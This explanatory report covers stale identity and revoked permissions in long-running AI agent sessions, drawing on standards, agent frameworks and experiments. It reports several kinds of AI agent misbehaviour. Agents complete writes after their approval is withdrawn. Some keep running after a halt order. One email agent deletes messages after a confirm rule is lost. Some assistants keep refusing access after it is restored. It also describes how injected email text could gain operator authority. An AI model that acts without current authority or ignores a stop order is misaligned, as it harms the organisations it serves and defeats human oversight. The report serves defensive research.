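# Stale identity and revoked permissions in long-running agent sessions

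## How an agent's knowledge of its user goes out of date

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model picks an action, such as searching a document store or sending a payment, other software performs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Many agents in companies work on behalf of the person who started the job, with some or all of that person's permissions, often for hours and sometimes for days. During that time, the person may change departments, lose an approval or resign. Unless somebody has built a way to update the agent's information about the person, it keeps using what it got at the start. The agent may then send a payment that the person is no longer authorized to make, or a useful job may stop halfway because one system has registered the change and the others have not.

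### What the model reads and what the agent may do

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so everything it needs must be in its context, the text it reads before each step. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles this text and sends it. If the model's reply specifies an action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop and notes that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task. A session is one run of this loop, including any pauses and restarts from saved state.

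When a user signs in, the platform looks up their name, department and role in the staff directory, and the harness writes these into the context in a line or two. The model learns who the user is from these lines, called the identity record. The record is ordinary text with no live link to the directory, so later changes to the directory don't update it.

The agent gets access to services through credentials, not through the identity record. Many systems issue these credentials under OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a person at another program without holding the person's password. OAuth has four roles. The user is the person who holds the permissions. The client is the program that acts for the user, here the agent's harness. The authorization server records what the user lets the client do (a grant) and issues an access token, a credential with a limited life. The backend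 is the service that holds the data or makes the payment, and the client shows it the token with each request. Many clients also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer and which they exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. Often a backend can verify an access token from its signature and expiry time alone, without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but the backend may keep accepting the token after someone has withdrawn the grant.

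### Dana's invoice job

Dana is a finance manager. On Monday at 09:00 she sets an agent to work through a backlog of supplier invoices. It has to match each invoice to its purchase order, pay the small ones and prepare the large ones for approval. She expects the job to take two days. At 11:22 the company moves her from finance to another department. Her password still works, she is still on the payroll, and nobody has thought about the agent.

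At 09:00, the company's decision, the agent's credentials and the model's context were consistent. By 11:23, the company had decided that Dana could no longer pay invoices, but the access token still let the agent pay them, and the model's context still described its user as a finance manager. Any one of these can change without the others. For example, a harness might correct the context but leave a valid payment token in place.

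Her old role survives in at least five places:

- The identity record in the context. The harness sends it again with every call, so on Tuesday afternoon the model may still be reading Monday morning's description of Dana.
- Summaries and saved memory. A two-day job can produce more text than a context holds, so the harness condenses the older parts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describe how summarising collapses many sourced records into one without sources. A phrase like "the user can approve payments" may survive with no date and no origin, and correcting the identity record does not correct it. A restart from a copy saved at 11:00 also brings the 11:00 version of Dana back.
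- The access token, and the refresh token behind it. Both date from a time when Dana had finance permissions.
- Caches in the backend. The payment service may keep its own copy of Dana's roles so that it need not query the directory at each request. Organisations often use a standard called SCIM to pass changes from the personnel system to such services. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for online identity, describes its use for employees who join, move roles or leave in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. A cached copy is only as fresh as the last update to reach it.
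- Jobs already handed to other services. Suppose that at 10:40 the agent scheduled a batch of payments for 06:00 on Tuesday and asked a second agent to chase missing purchase orders. Stopping Dana's session stops neither of them.

Each place has its own staleness window, the time between the change and the moment that component acts on it. The token's window ends when the token expires, if not sooner. The identity record's window can last the full two days. For payments, the most important window is that of the component that makes the final check before the money goes out. If the payment service rejects requests at 11:23, the old line in the context causes some failed calls and a confusing log. If the service accepts them, a payment is stopped only if the context has changed and the model acts on the change.

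Refusing payments does not stop the agent from sharing what it has already read. On Tuesday it will send Dana a report about supplier accounts that she may no longer be entitled to see. The OpenID Foundation advises companies to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. In a long session, this means checking the recipient's permissions again at the end.

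### Expiry, transfer, withdrawal and departure

Four events can look alike from inside a session because each may appear to the agent as a refused request, but they call for quite different responses.

An expired token has reached the end of its planned life, which doesn't imply that Dana has lost any permissions. The harness should request a new token from the authorization server and continue if it receives one. If the server refuses, the work should pause until someone finds out why, because the reason may be anything from a closed account to a routine requirement that Dana sign in again. Treating a successful renewal as proof that her permissions are current is more dangerous than mistaking expiry for a loss of access, because a server can renew a token without checking her role.

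Dana's role changes at 11:22. This case is awkward because her account should stay open and she can still do much of what she could do on Monday morning, but the agent should stop making payments and reading supplier accounts. The invoices still need paying, so the agent should save its progress and someone in finance should take over the job under their own authority, including anything the agent had prepared but not yet sent.

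How many of the payments must stop depends on whether the agent was making them under its own rights or the user's. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry project on secure AI deployment, separates these two kinds of rights and recommends tokens that name both the agent and the user. Its worked example is an invoice agent, with a sample rule that allows a payment only if the agent has the invoice-agent role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. If the rule required Dana's role instead of the analyst's, her transfer would stop the payments at once, provided that the payment service looked up her role when each request arrived. If the service took her role from a token issued at 09:00, a payment request would still meet every condition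 at 11:23.

Some payments will be half done at that moment. The Coalition for Secure AI allows a grace period for operations already under way, but prefers rapid revocation (the early withdrawal of a grant, token, role or account) where the risk is high. It puts financial operations in its highest risk class. So a grace period for Dana's agent should only let it finish or reverse a payment it has already begun, not start new ones.

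Now suppose that Dana stays in finance, and at 11:22 her director withdraws approval for payments to one supplier whose invoices look odd. Her role hasn't changed and her token is still valid. The agent should stop paying that supplier and keep paying the others. Revoking her token would stop the other payments too, and checking her role wouldn't detect the change, so the company needs to have recorded the approval as a separate grant that the payment service can look up. Without that record, the agent may learn of the director's decision only through a message in its context, and whether it stops the payments then depends on how the model responds to that message.

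If Dana leaves the company and IT closes her account, nothing should continue on her authority, including the agent's own calls, the refresh token, Tuesday's payment batch and the second agent's enquiries. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that when someone revokes a delegation, every delegation downstream of it should lapse too. A colleague who still wants the work finished should start it again with a new sign-in.

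In discussing agents' own identities, the OpenID Foundation distinguishes revocation, which ends an active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the identity and all its entitlements. An identity that has only lost its current credentials may keep its registrations and trust relationships in other systems. The same can be true of Dana's account, and companies are not always able to clean it up. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes teams inside large enterprises building servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools published in late 2024. Each team made its own security arrangements. Some servers had no authentication and others used one fixed key for all callers, so there was "no clean offboarding" and no single way to turn off a person's access. Where everyone shares a key, closing Dana's account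 has no effect on that server, because the key never identified her.

### Checking at one time and acting at another

Much of this trouble is an old programming error called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a condition, does something else, and then acts as though the condition still held. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. An attacker or an unrelated process may change something between two of an agent's actions, but the agent proceeds as if nothing had changed. The paper's benchmark marks a task as vulnerable when an earlier tool call reads the state of a resource, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on that state staying the same.

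A permission can also change between the check and the use, and in one respect it is more exposed than a calendar. *Mind the Gap* reasonably leaves out tasks with a single tool call, since the flaw needs a check and a later use. With permissions, one call can be enough, because the check took place when Dana signed in, before the agent had called any tools.

Checking more often narrows the gap without closing it. Say the harness queries the directory before every payment. One second before 11:22 the answer is that Dana is a finance manager, at 11:22 the transfer takes effect, and one second later the payment goes out. The gap has shrunk from as much as two days to two seconds. For small invoices that is probably fine. For a large transfer it may not be, and the remedy is a commit-time check, which tests current authority in the same indivisible step as the write it permits. Without one, the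 agent can still produce an unauthorized effect, a lasting change made when no valid grant covered it. (Even a commit-time check is only as good as the record it consults. If the personnel department enters Dana's transfer a day late, the payment service has no way of detecting it.)

Ding and colleagues generalize this into a requirement they call authority monotonicity. Stored information may influence an action only if a current, unrevoked authority covers it, and authority may narrow over time but may never silently widen again. A system therefore has to check authority both when it accepts the information and when it acts on it. In Dana's case, the platform made the first check at 09:00, but nothing described so far guarantees that it will make the second.

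### How far research and standards have got

Researchers have paid little attention to authority, meaning what permits a piece of stored information to influence an action. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and labelled each by which of six properties of stored information it dealt with. Only 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six, while 160 dealt with whether information can be revised. Under a separate set of labels, 269 dealt with retrieving information.

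The survey presents these as rough estimates, and the labels are somewhat noisy. On a sample of 236 works, agreement with a second coder was 0.74 for the six properties. Eight of the fifteen search rounds targeted authority, deletion, rollback and similar topics, and supplied 171 of the 435 works, so authority would probably have had an even smaller share in a neutral sample. A developer would also learn little about Dana's case from the 72 works. The survey found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them while an agent runs, letting them lapse with age, or establishing afterwards whether the authority for an action was current.

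Tests of agents have a similar gap. Ding and colleagues discuss the STALE benchmark, which tests whether an agent can tell that a stored value is out of date, but not whether it then avoids tool calls that depend on that value, which is what Dana's employer would care about.

Standards bodies have been quicker to identify the problem. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that conventional identity systems assume long-lived users, coarse roles and "authenticate once, trust for the session", and that none of this suits agents whose behaviour and security context change quickly. The assumption was tolerable for human users because a person's session seldom outlasts the working day, and people know when they have changed jobs. If Dana still has access to the finance system at noon, she would have to misuse it deliberately. Her agent will keep paying invoices because nobody has told it that she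 changed jobs.

The OpenID Foundation similarly finds that today's methods work for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation while the user waits for an answer, but not for agents that keep running in the background or cross between organisations. Its example is an agent that spends days or weeks onboarding a new employee, a pattern it considers fundamentally incompatible with short-lived tokens tied to a user's session. It calls revocation "largely unsolved", especially where one agent has passed its permissions on to another.

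NIST has mostly asked questions so far. Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should handle the revocation of agents' keys, and whether they can update authorization policies when an agent's context changes, though their example is an agent that gains new tools, not a user who loses a role. Booth and colleagues' paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that grew out of those comments, argues that most of the trouble comes from problems identity managers have dealt with for decades, now at greater speed and scale. Developers give agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get something running, and they overlook that a short-lived agent should have equally short-lived credentials and authorizations.

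That is sound advice for an agent that runs for ten minutes, but it does not settle how to handle one that runs for two days. The OpenID Foundation would give such an agent a durable identity, separate from that of the user who started it, so that it can authenticate throughout the job. The Foundation concedes that such an identity is a high-value target for attackers. In Dana's case, closing her account would also no longer stop the agent, because it would not depend on her sign-in. Somebody would have to specify which of its permissions depend on her still being a finance manager.

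## Agent frameworks that write the user's role into the prompt

A small amount of code in the harness determines whether Dana's agent still reads Monday morning's description of her on Tuesday. Most developers build their harness with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and a place to keep data about the user. The main frameworks all let a developer copy the user's role into the prompt, but leave the developer to keep the copy current.

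### Where the frameworks store the role

OpenAI's Agents SDK most clearly separates the information available to the model from the information available to tools. The developer passes in an object with data such as the user's name and ID. Tools can read this object, but the framework does not send it to the model. According to OpenAI's *Context management*, a developer who wants the model to know the user's role must supply it through the instructions, the input, a tool's result or a search. The instructions can be a fixed string or a function that generates a string.

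In LangChain, another common framework, the role can look more current than it is. LangChain's *Context engineering in agents* includes permissions in "runtime context", which it describes as static configuration for one conversation. In its example, a function reads the user's role from there and adds a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. For an administrator, the sentence is "You have admin access. You can perform all operations." According to LangChain's *dynamicSystemPromptMiddleware* reference page, this kind of function runs right before each call to the model, but LangChain notes elsewhere that the data it reads "does not change during execution". An agent built this way would write Dana's role into the prompt hundreds of times over two days, always using the value from 09:00.

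Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) keeps data such as the user's role in a dictionary that code can update while the agent runs. Google's *State* describes how a developer writes a placeholder in the instructions, which the framework fills from the dictionary before passing the instructions to the model. If code corrects the role in the dictionary, the model therefore receives the corrected role.

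Amazon Bedrock Agents stores two kinds of attributes with different lifetimes. According to AWS's *Control agent session context*, session attributes last for the whole session and go to the code behind the tools. Prompt session attributes last for one turn (one request from the application) and also go to the model if the developer has left a placeholder for them in the prompt template. The application can change either kind during a conversation. The sample HR assistant in AWS's *Prompt and Session Attributes* gets the employee's name and ID from the company's sign-in system and keeps them for the whole session.

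A name and an ID are sensible to keep that long because they seldom change, but a role isn't. A tool that takes Dana's ID from the session and looks up her role in the directory each time it runs will get her current role, whereas a tool that takes "finance manager" from the session may act on a two-day-old record.

### Four ways to refresh the record

| Method | Who triggers it | Cost | Typical failure |
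|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the instructions before each step | The harness, every time | A directory query per step, and reprocessing whenever the text changes | The code rebuilds from a copy saved at the start |
| Append a dated notice | The harness, when it hears of a change | One or two lines of text | Nobody tells the harness, or a summary drops the notice |
| Give the model a lookup tool | The model | An extra call and its result | The model doesn't call it, or ignores the answer |
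| End the session and start another | An administrator or the harness | A new sign-in and lost working context | Saved memory brings the old role back |

Rebuilding is the only one of these that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but the function has to query the directory and needs a rule for when the directory doesn't respond. Reusing the last known role keeps the job running, but it is the wrong choice for payments.

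Starting a new session is the cleanest option in theory, and the right one if a colleague is taking over Dana's invoices. The agent will need a list of the invoices it has finished, kept separately from the conversation, because reloading the conversation reloads the old role. In ADK, any value whose key begins with `user:` carries over by design into all of that user's later sessions in the same application, so a role stored that way survives the restart.

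### What it costs to change early text

Developers have a financial reason to leave the identity record unchanged. With prompt caching, a model provider saves its intermediate work on a request and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. If even one character changes, the provider must process everything after it again.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the savings from caching in over 500 research sessions with instructions 10,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). With its best caching setup, each of four models cost between 41% and 80% less than without caching. For the runs without caching, they put a new random identifier at the start of the instructions in each request, to stand in for the timestamps and user details that developers often put there. They recommend moving such details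 to the end of the system prompt. That keeps the instructions cached when the details change, but not the conversation that follows, which by Tuesday will be most of what Dana's agent reads.

Rebuilding the role line, though, adds to the cost only when the role changes, because an identical line leaves the cache intact. According to LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests on to model providers, cached text for Anthropic's Claude models costs a tenth of the normal rate, and writing text to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal rate. With a context of 200,000 tokens, an ordinary step costs as much as 20,000 uncached tokens. The step after Dana's transfer costs as much as 250,000, which is 12.5 times the usual price, but this happens only once. A line that includes the current time would incur that higher price at every step.

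Caches also expire after five minutes to 24 hours, depending on the provider. An agent that resumes after a long pause may have to pay for a full read anyway, so rebuilding the record then adds little cost. The record is also most likely to be wrong at that point.

Newer Claude models add a second problem. The harness sends back the model's earlier reasoning with each request, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this reasoning is tied to everything that came before it. If the harness edits the system prompt, the tool list or an earlier message, the request may fail with an error, or the model may have to continue without the reasoning.

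### Old lines, new lines and summaries

A notice avoids both problems because it leaves the earlier text alone. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how a harness can add a system message partway through a conversation. If the new message conflicts with the original system prompt, the new message takes precedence. The harness can use the same mechanism to withdraw a tool from that point on, so it could remove the payment tool and explain why.

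But the old line is still there, so the model now reads that Dana is a finance manager and, many pages later, that she isn't. Google Cloud's *Variables*, which documents a similar feature in another of Google's agent builders, warns that models may follow values appended to the history slightly less well, because they are further from the instructions that refer to them. Models can also overlook the newer of two values. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the system included the latest value among the memories it gave the agent in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Those tests did not concern permissions, but they are a good reason to specify in a notice which line it replaces.

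Contradictions can also make an agent too cautious. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing agents on three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses it and then regains it. In the third version, an assistant may keep refusing access because it relies on the earlier denial.

Compaction, in which the harness summarises a long conversation, causes a worse problem. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced ConPACT, a test of whether instructions about how to do a task survive compaction. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), compaction kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints on that test. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times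 as often as descriptions of what to build.

The line that calls Dana a finance manager is in the system prompt, which compaction normally leaves alone. The 11:22 notice is in the conversation, which compaction rewrites, and it is a prohibition, the kind of instruction most likely to disappear. A summary made at 15:00 could therefore leave the model with the grant but not the revocation. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a similar case from February 2026, in which compaction removed an owner's instruction that an email agent confirm before acting. The agent then deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

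One remedy is to extract constraints in a separate pass and keep them word for word beside the summary. This preserved most of them on ConPACT. A harness can also correct the system prompt during compaction, which adds very little work because the harness is already replacing most of the text after the prompt.

### Whether models notice that time has passed

A lookup tool helps only if the model calls it, which requires some sense of how old its information is. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an assistant has already used a tool and the user then asks a question the earlier result might answer. The subjects range from regulations, which hardly change, to stock prices. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People judged whether the assistant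 should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the answer was clear.

They then tested 18 models, using a score on which guessing gets 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, even where people saw no need. They also called tools more as conversations grew longer, and may have been using the number of turns to estimate elapsed time. That would be a poor estimate for an agent that sits idle overnight between two steps. A one-line reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and further training on such cases produced large gains in the open models that received it.

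Later models are better at checking the clock, but some don't act on what they find. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded an appointment, such as a medical check-up, in a conversation, moved a simulated clock one or four months past it, and had the user ask how to plan the evening. Four of the five models tested nearly always checked the clock when the question left out the date. But in 42 of the 92 cases where a model checked the clock after the appointment had passed, its answer treated the appointment as upcoming. In 342 of 346 responses with visible reasoning, the model noted that the date had passed, but in 116 of those 342 it still gave outdated advice. The rate varied widely by model, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash doing this in 58 of 87 responses and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84.

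Stating the conclusion for the model reduced outdated answers the most. Adding today's date to the question cut them from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs, while adding a note on whether the event's date had passed cut them from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. So a harness should write that Dana lost her payment permission at 11:22 on Monday, rather than rely on the model to compare two timestamps. The model may still infer too much from such a note. About half the answers that followed one used wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the record showed that the user had attended.

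Dana's case is harder than an appointment in one respect. An appointment has a date, so a model can work out that it has passed, but nothing in the words "finance manager" indicates when they will stop being true. The most a model can infer is that the line is old and worth checking. And a written expiry is no guarantee either. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, tested whether 38 models could use items such as links and session tokens before they expired and without altering them. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of its runs. (Most of the tasks combined a deadline with exact copying, so not all of the failures were about time.)

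### Telling a real update from a claim

Suppose that on Monday afternoon the words "Dana is a finance manager again" appear in the context. They might come from the staff directory, from Dana, or from an email the agent opened. The model can't verify a signature or call HR. Its main evidence is the label that the harness attaches to each piece of text, marking it as an instruction from the operator (the company running the agent), a message from the user, or a tool result. Developers train their models to weigh these differently. When a system message and a user message conflict, Claude follows the system message, and OpenAI likewise ranks input messages below instructions in its "chain of command".

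The harness therefore has to send real role updates through the operator's channel and keep other people's text out of it. If it pastes the result of a directory lookup into a user message, the model can't distinguish it from something Dana typed. If it copies an email into a system message, whoever wrote the email gains the operator's authority, which is why Anthropic warns against putting tool output or web content in system messages.

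Text can also get into that channel indirectly. ADK lets developers save an agent's answer in the same dictionary that fills the placeholders in the instructions, and other code can write there too. If any of these writes sets the key for the user's role, a sentence from a supplier's invoice could become an instruction about Dana's permissions at the next step. Only the code that queries the directory should be able to write that key.

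A model may ignore even a genuine notice sent through the right channel. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and Anthropic cautions that they may ignore a system message placed right after a tool result. Anthropic still recommends system messages for notices from the harness, but in an unattended job, nearly every point where the harness can insert one comes right after a tool result. Another setting removes a message once the next user message or tool result arrives. This is useful for reminders, but a revocation sent that way would last only one step.

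A lookup tool's results arrive in the same channel as the suppliers' documents, so the operator's instructions should name it as the only tool whose results count as evidence of a role. The harness can also require less evidence to pause a permission than to restore it. If Dana types that she has left finance, the agent can pause her payments while it checks, since this does little harm. It should wait for the directory to confirm her return before resuming them, even if she types that she is back.

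The harness also relies on earlier components to identify the user correctly. *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session* (Stevens, 2026) describes an ADK agent behind an application server that checks the employee's Microsoft sign-in and passes the agent a user ID. The agent doesn't receive the sign-in token, so any other program with permission to call it could supply someone else's ID.

### When the prompt is the only limit

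The damage a stale role can do depends on which account the tools use. In the most dangerous arrangement, every tool runs under one service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and has enough rights for all the agent's users. Each service then receives all the agent's requests from that one account, and the employee who made the request "has dropped out of the picture" (Stevens, 2026, *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*).

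LangChain's example has a second sentence, for users who may only view data: "You have read-only access." If the agent used a shared account with full rights, that instruction to the model would be the only access control for such a user, because the account itself could delete records.

In Dana's case, requests to the payment service would come from the same invoice agent at 11:21 and 11:23. As with a shared key, neither her transfer nor the closing of her account would stop the payments. No failed request would alert anyone, and the payment service's log would list the agent for every payment, so nobody could tell from it afterwards which ones Dana's job had made.

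Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who doesn't have them. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* attributes part of the problem to the common format for access tokens. A token issued to an agent has no standard field for the user the agent is working for, and a token issued to a user identifies the type of agent but not the particular session.

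A tool's design can make this worse. In one sample tool from LangChain's guide, which searches orders, the model fills in the user's ID as an argument. Under a shared account, a wrong ID could return another person's orders. In OpenAI's sample, the tool reads the user from the object that the model never sees, so the model can't change whom the request is for. LangChain's guide also shows how to choose the model's tools based on the user's role, so that a viewer's agent has no delete tool. This is much stronger protection than a sentence in the prompt, but if the filter reads Dana's role from 09:00, her agent keeps its payment tool.

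Stevens decides separately for each service whose identity to use. The agent searches documents with a token for the employee, so it finds only what the employee could read. For email, it can only propose a message, which the application server sends under the identity of the employee who approves it. The agent uses its own identity only for a database where its tasks read a fixed set of tables. If Dana's company handled payments as Stevens handles email, a named employee would have to approve each one, and the payment service could look up that employee's current role whatever the prompt said about Dana.

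## An experiment in which approval is withdrawn during the task

Unless a service checks Dana's current role before each payment, the company depends on the model to find out about her transfer and act on it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested how well five models do this. During the task in each test, either the agent lost an approval or a fact behind the approval changed.

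Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, have weights that anyone can download. The others are OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude models, Fable and Sonnet. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, took its headline figures from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A November revision reports results for all five models, and the results differ a great deal between them.

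### Eighteen tasks with a change in the middle

The main study has 18 synthetic tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a service's record. A simulated owner keeps the facts that determine whether the agent may make the change, such as which approvals are current, which version of the record they cover and whether earlier steps are ready. The prompt states the authorization rule, so the agent doesn't have to guess that a withdrawn approval matters. Each run allows at most 16 model calls.

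The owner withdraws the approval or changes a fact after the agent has first prepared or attempted the write. By then the agent may already have seen evidence that it can go ahead, as Dana's agent had at 09:00. The experiment has three conditions. In the silent condition, nobody tells the agent about the change. In the notice condition, the agent receives a message about it. In the status condition, nobody tells the agent, but it has a tool to look up its current authorization.

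The table covers runs in which the service applied whatever the agent submitted, so only the model could prevent an unauthorized change. It counts unauthorized completions, in which the agent finished the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make. Each model had 36 runs per condition, two for each task. Fable's provider refused to process some requests, so Fable's row counts only the runs the model answered.

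| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

When nobody told them, all five models broke the rule in most runs, from 69% for GPT to 94% for Gemma. Up to two more runs in each cell produced an unauthorized effect without finishing the task.

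### What a notice changes

A notice nearly eliminated unauthorized completions by GPT, Sonnet and Fable, which together made one in 95 answered runs. It helped Gemma a lot and Qwen somewhat, but Qwen still went ahead in 15 of 36 runs.

Older models did worse on a similar test. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested agents that were running a routine health check on a server and received an order to halt after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. When the order arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but kept going. When it arrived at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the order in command output, stopped in 80% of its runs. The agents in Santos-Grueiro's study had newer models and a prompt that explained in advance why news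 of withdrawn approval would matter, and either difference could explain their better results.

An agent that receives a notice can sometimes still finish by another route, for example under a second approval that is still valid, so stopping is not always right. In the parallel runs with a service that checked authority, Santos-Grueiro found that this was possible in 42 of 108 cases for each model, or about 14 in every 36. After a notice in the unchecked runs, GPT finished with authority in 11 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 8, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in 2. Fable did so in 10 of the 23 it answered. Most of the runs that ended without a write were probably correct, but Sonnet, Gemma and Qwen also seem to have given up, or gone ahead wrongly, in cases where they could have finished properly.

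Redirecting an agent appears to be harder than stopping it. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), users corrected their request when an agent was about 60% of the way through a web task. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of six models, completed a little over half of the corrected tasks. However, the users changed only what they wanted, so the agent's permissions stayed the same.

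### Changes the agent could have found

The silent results include both changes that an agent could have discovered by rereading a record before it wrote and changes that no tool exposed. If Dana's director withdraws approval for a supplier in a system that her agent can't query, even a careful model will keep paying that supplier. A missed change can therefore show that a model was inattentive only if rereading would have revealed it. The other missed changes show that an agent can't be relied on to protect a service that accepts every write.

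The status condition is better evidence of inattention, because the agent had a tool for looking up its authorization. GPT's unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Nobody had told it about the change, so it must have used the tool at the right time. Qwen's count didn't fall, and Gemma's fell by only two. Sonnet's fell from 30 to 22, but Santos-Grueiro's 95% intervals for the two results (68–92% and 45–75%) overlap, so the tool may have made no difference. Some of the failures may not be due to inattention, since the owner may have withdrawn approval just after the agent checked.

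In some systems, the model cannot check for changes between requesting a write and the write being carried out. LangChain has a feature that holds a proposed write until a person approves it. The person sees the record as it was when the model requested the write, and LangChain carries out the approved write without checking again. Santos-Grueiro ran five cases per model in which the owner changed something the agent could have read. In the 23 runs that reached the change, all 28 writes went through without authority. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so even a model that always rechecked would have failed.

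### How firm the counts are

With one run per case, some of the difference between silent and notice runs could be chance, because two runs of the same task may diverge before the owner changes anything. Santos-Grueiro therefore made a stricter comparison, using only pairs of runs that matched up to the change. Of 36 planned pairs per model, 34 qualified for Sonnet, 32 for Gemma, 22 for Qwen, 20 for GPT and 19 for Fable. In 15 of GPT's 16 excluded pairs, its tool calls differed before the change.

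Qwen looks better on this comparison. One of the original task ideas could not run safely and had to be replaced. Excluding the replacement leaves 20 pairs for Qwen, in which its unauthorized completions fall from 13 to 3. In some of the excluded runs, Qwen prepared the change and wrote it in the same step, so a notice that arrived after the preparation was too late. Some of the cases in which Qwen seems to ignore a notice are therefore cases in which it had no chance to read one before making the change. A harness could fix this by requiring the two steps to be separate.

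Fable's figures come from a selected set of tasks because its provider refused a request at some point in 107 of 288 runs, including every run of three tasks. Six other tasks had no refusals. The change of permission doesn't seem to have caused the refusals, since they affected 26 of 72 runs without a change (36%) and 81 of 216 with one (38%). Most refusals came at the first request. Nobody knows how Fable would have behaved on the tasks it never attempted, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

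The intervals also treat every run as independent, although each task appears twice in each condition. The large gaps, such as GPT's fall from 25 to 1, would remain even after a large correction for this, but a ranking of the models in the silent column would not. These rates don't predict how often agents do this in real work, because every case was chosen to contain a change that mattered.

### Full marks for an unauthorized change

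Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of failure. Santos-Grueiro added an authorization policy to existing tasks in which an agent handles requests from a shop's customers. The official scorer gave full credit to changes that the policy did not authorize. A scorer that compares the shop's final database with the correct one cannot detect that the agent lost its permission before writing the expected values.

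A scorer can miss violations of a benchmark's own rules, as well as violations of a policy added later that it was never designed to enforce. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 retail runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. In 17 of them, the agent opened product records before it had authenticated the customer, and 13 of those runs got full marks. In three others, the agent changed a delivery address after it had modified the items in the order, which the shop's policy forbids. All three got full marks because the final database was the same as if the agent had followed the permitted order.

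These numbers are too small to show that agents on τ²-bench usually break the rules, but they mean that a company can't use a high score on such a test as evidence that an agent respects a withdrawn approval.

The choice of policy also affects how many violations a study finds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which looked for unauthorized writes by tool-using agents, reports a rate of 15.2% under its default policy. The rate falls to 13.3% if the agent may make any change to a record it already has permission to alter, and to 7.6% if only writes visible outside the organization count. The ranking of the models changes much less, with a correlation of at least 0.83 between each version and the default. Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies for both the customer-service and the coding tasks, so the differences between conditions deserve more trust than any single rate.

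### When the model reads that a record is stale

In a separate study of a narrower decision, Santos-Grueiro gave each model 54 synthetic tasks involving browsers, business tools or several cooperating agents. In one, an agent's approval to change a ticket goes stale before the write. Each task ran once with nothing wrong and four times with something that removed the agent's authority, such as an expired approval, a newer version of the record or a cancelled branch of the work. Just before its final answer, the model received the result of a validity check, which flagged 215 of the 216 altered runs. The model then had to answer "safe_commit" or "abort" and could not check anything again.

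| Model | Committed despite a flag | Committed when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Sonnet | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Fable | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |

The July version's headline result was that agents still committed in 207 of 216 runs after losing authority. That result is Qwen's row, and on these tasks it does not extend to the other models, which hardly ever wrote after a flag.

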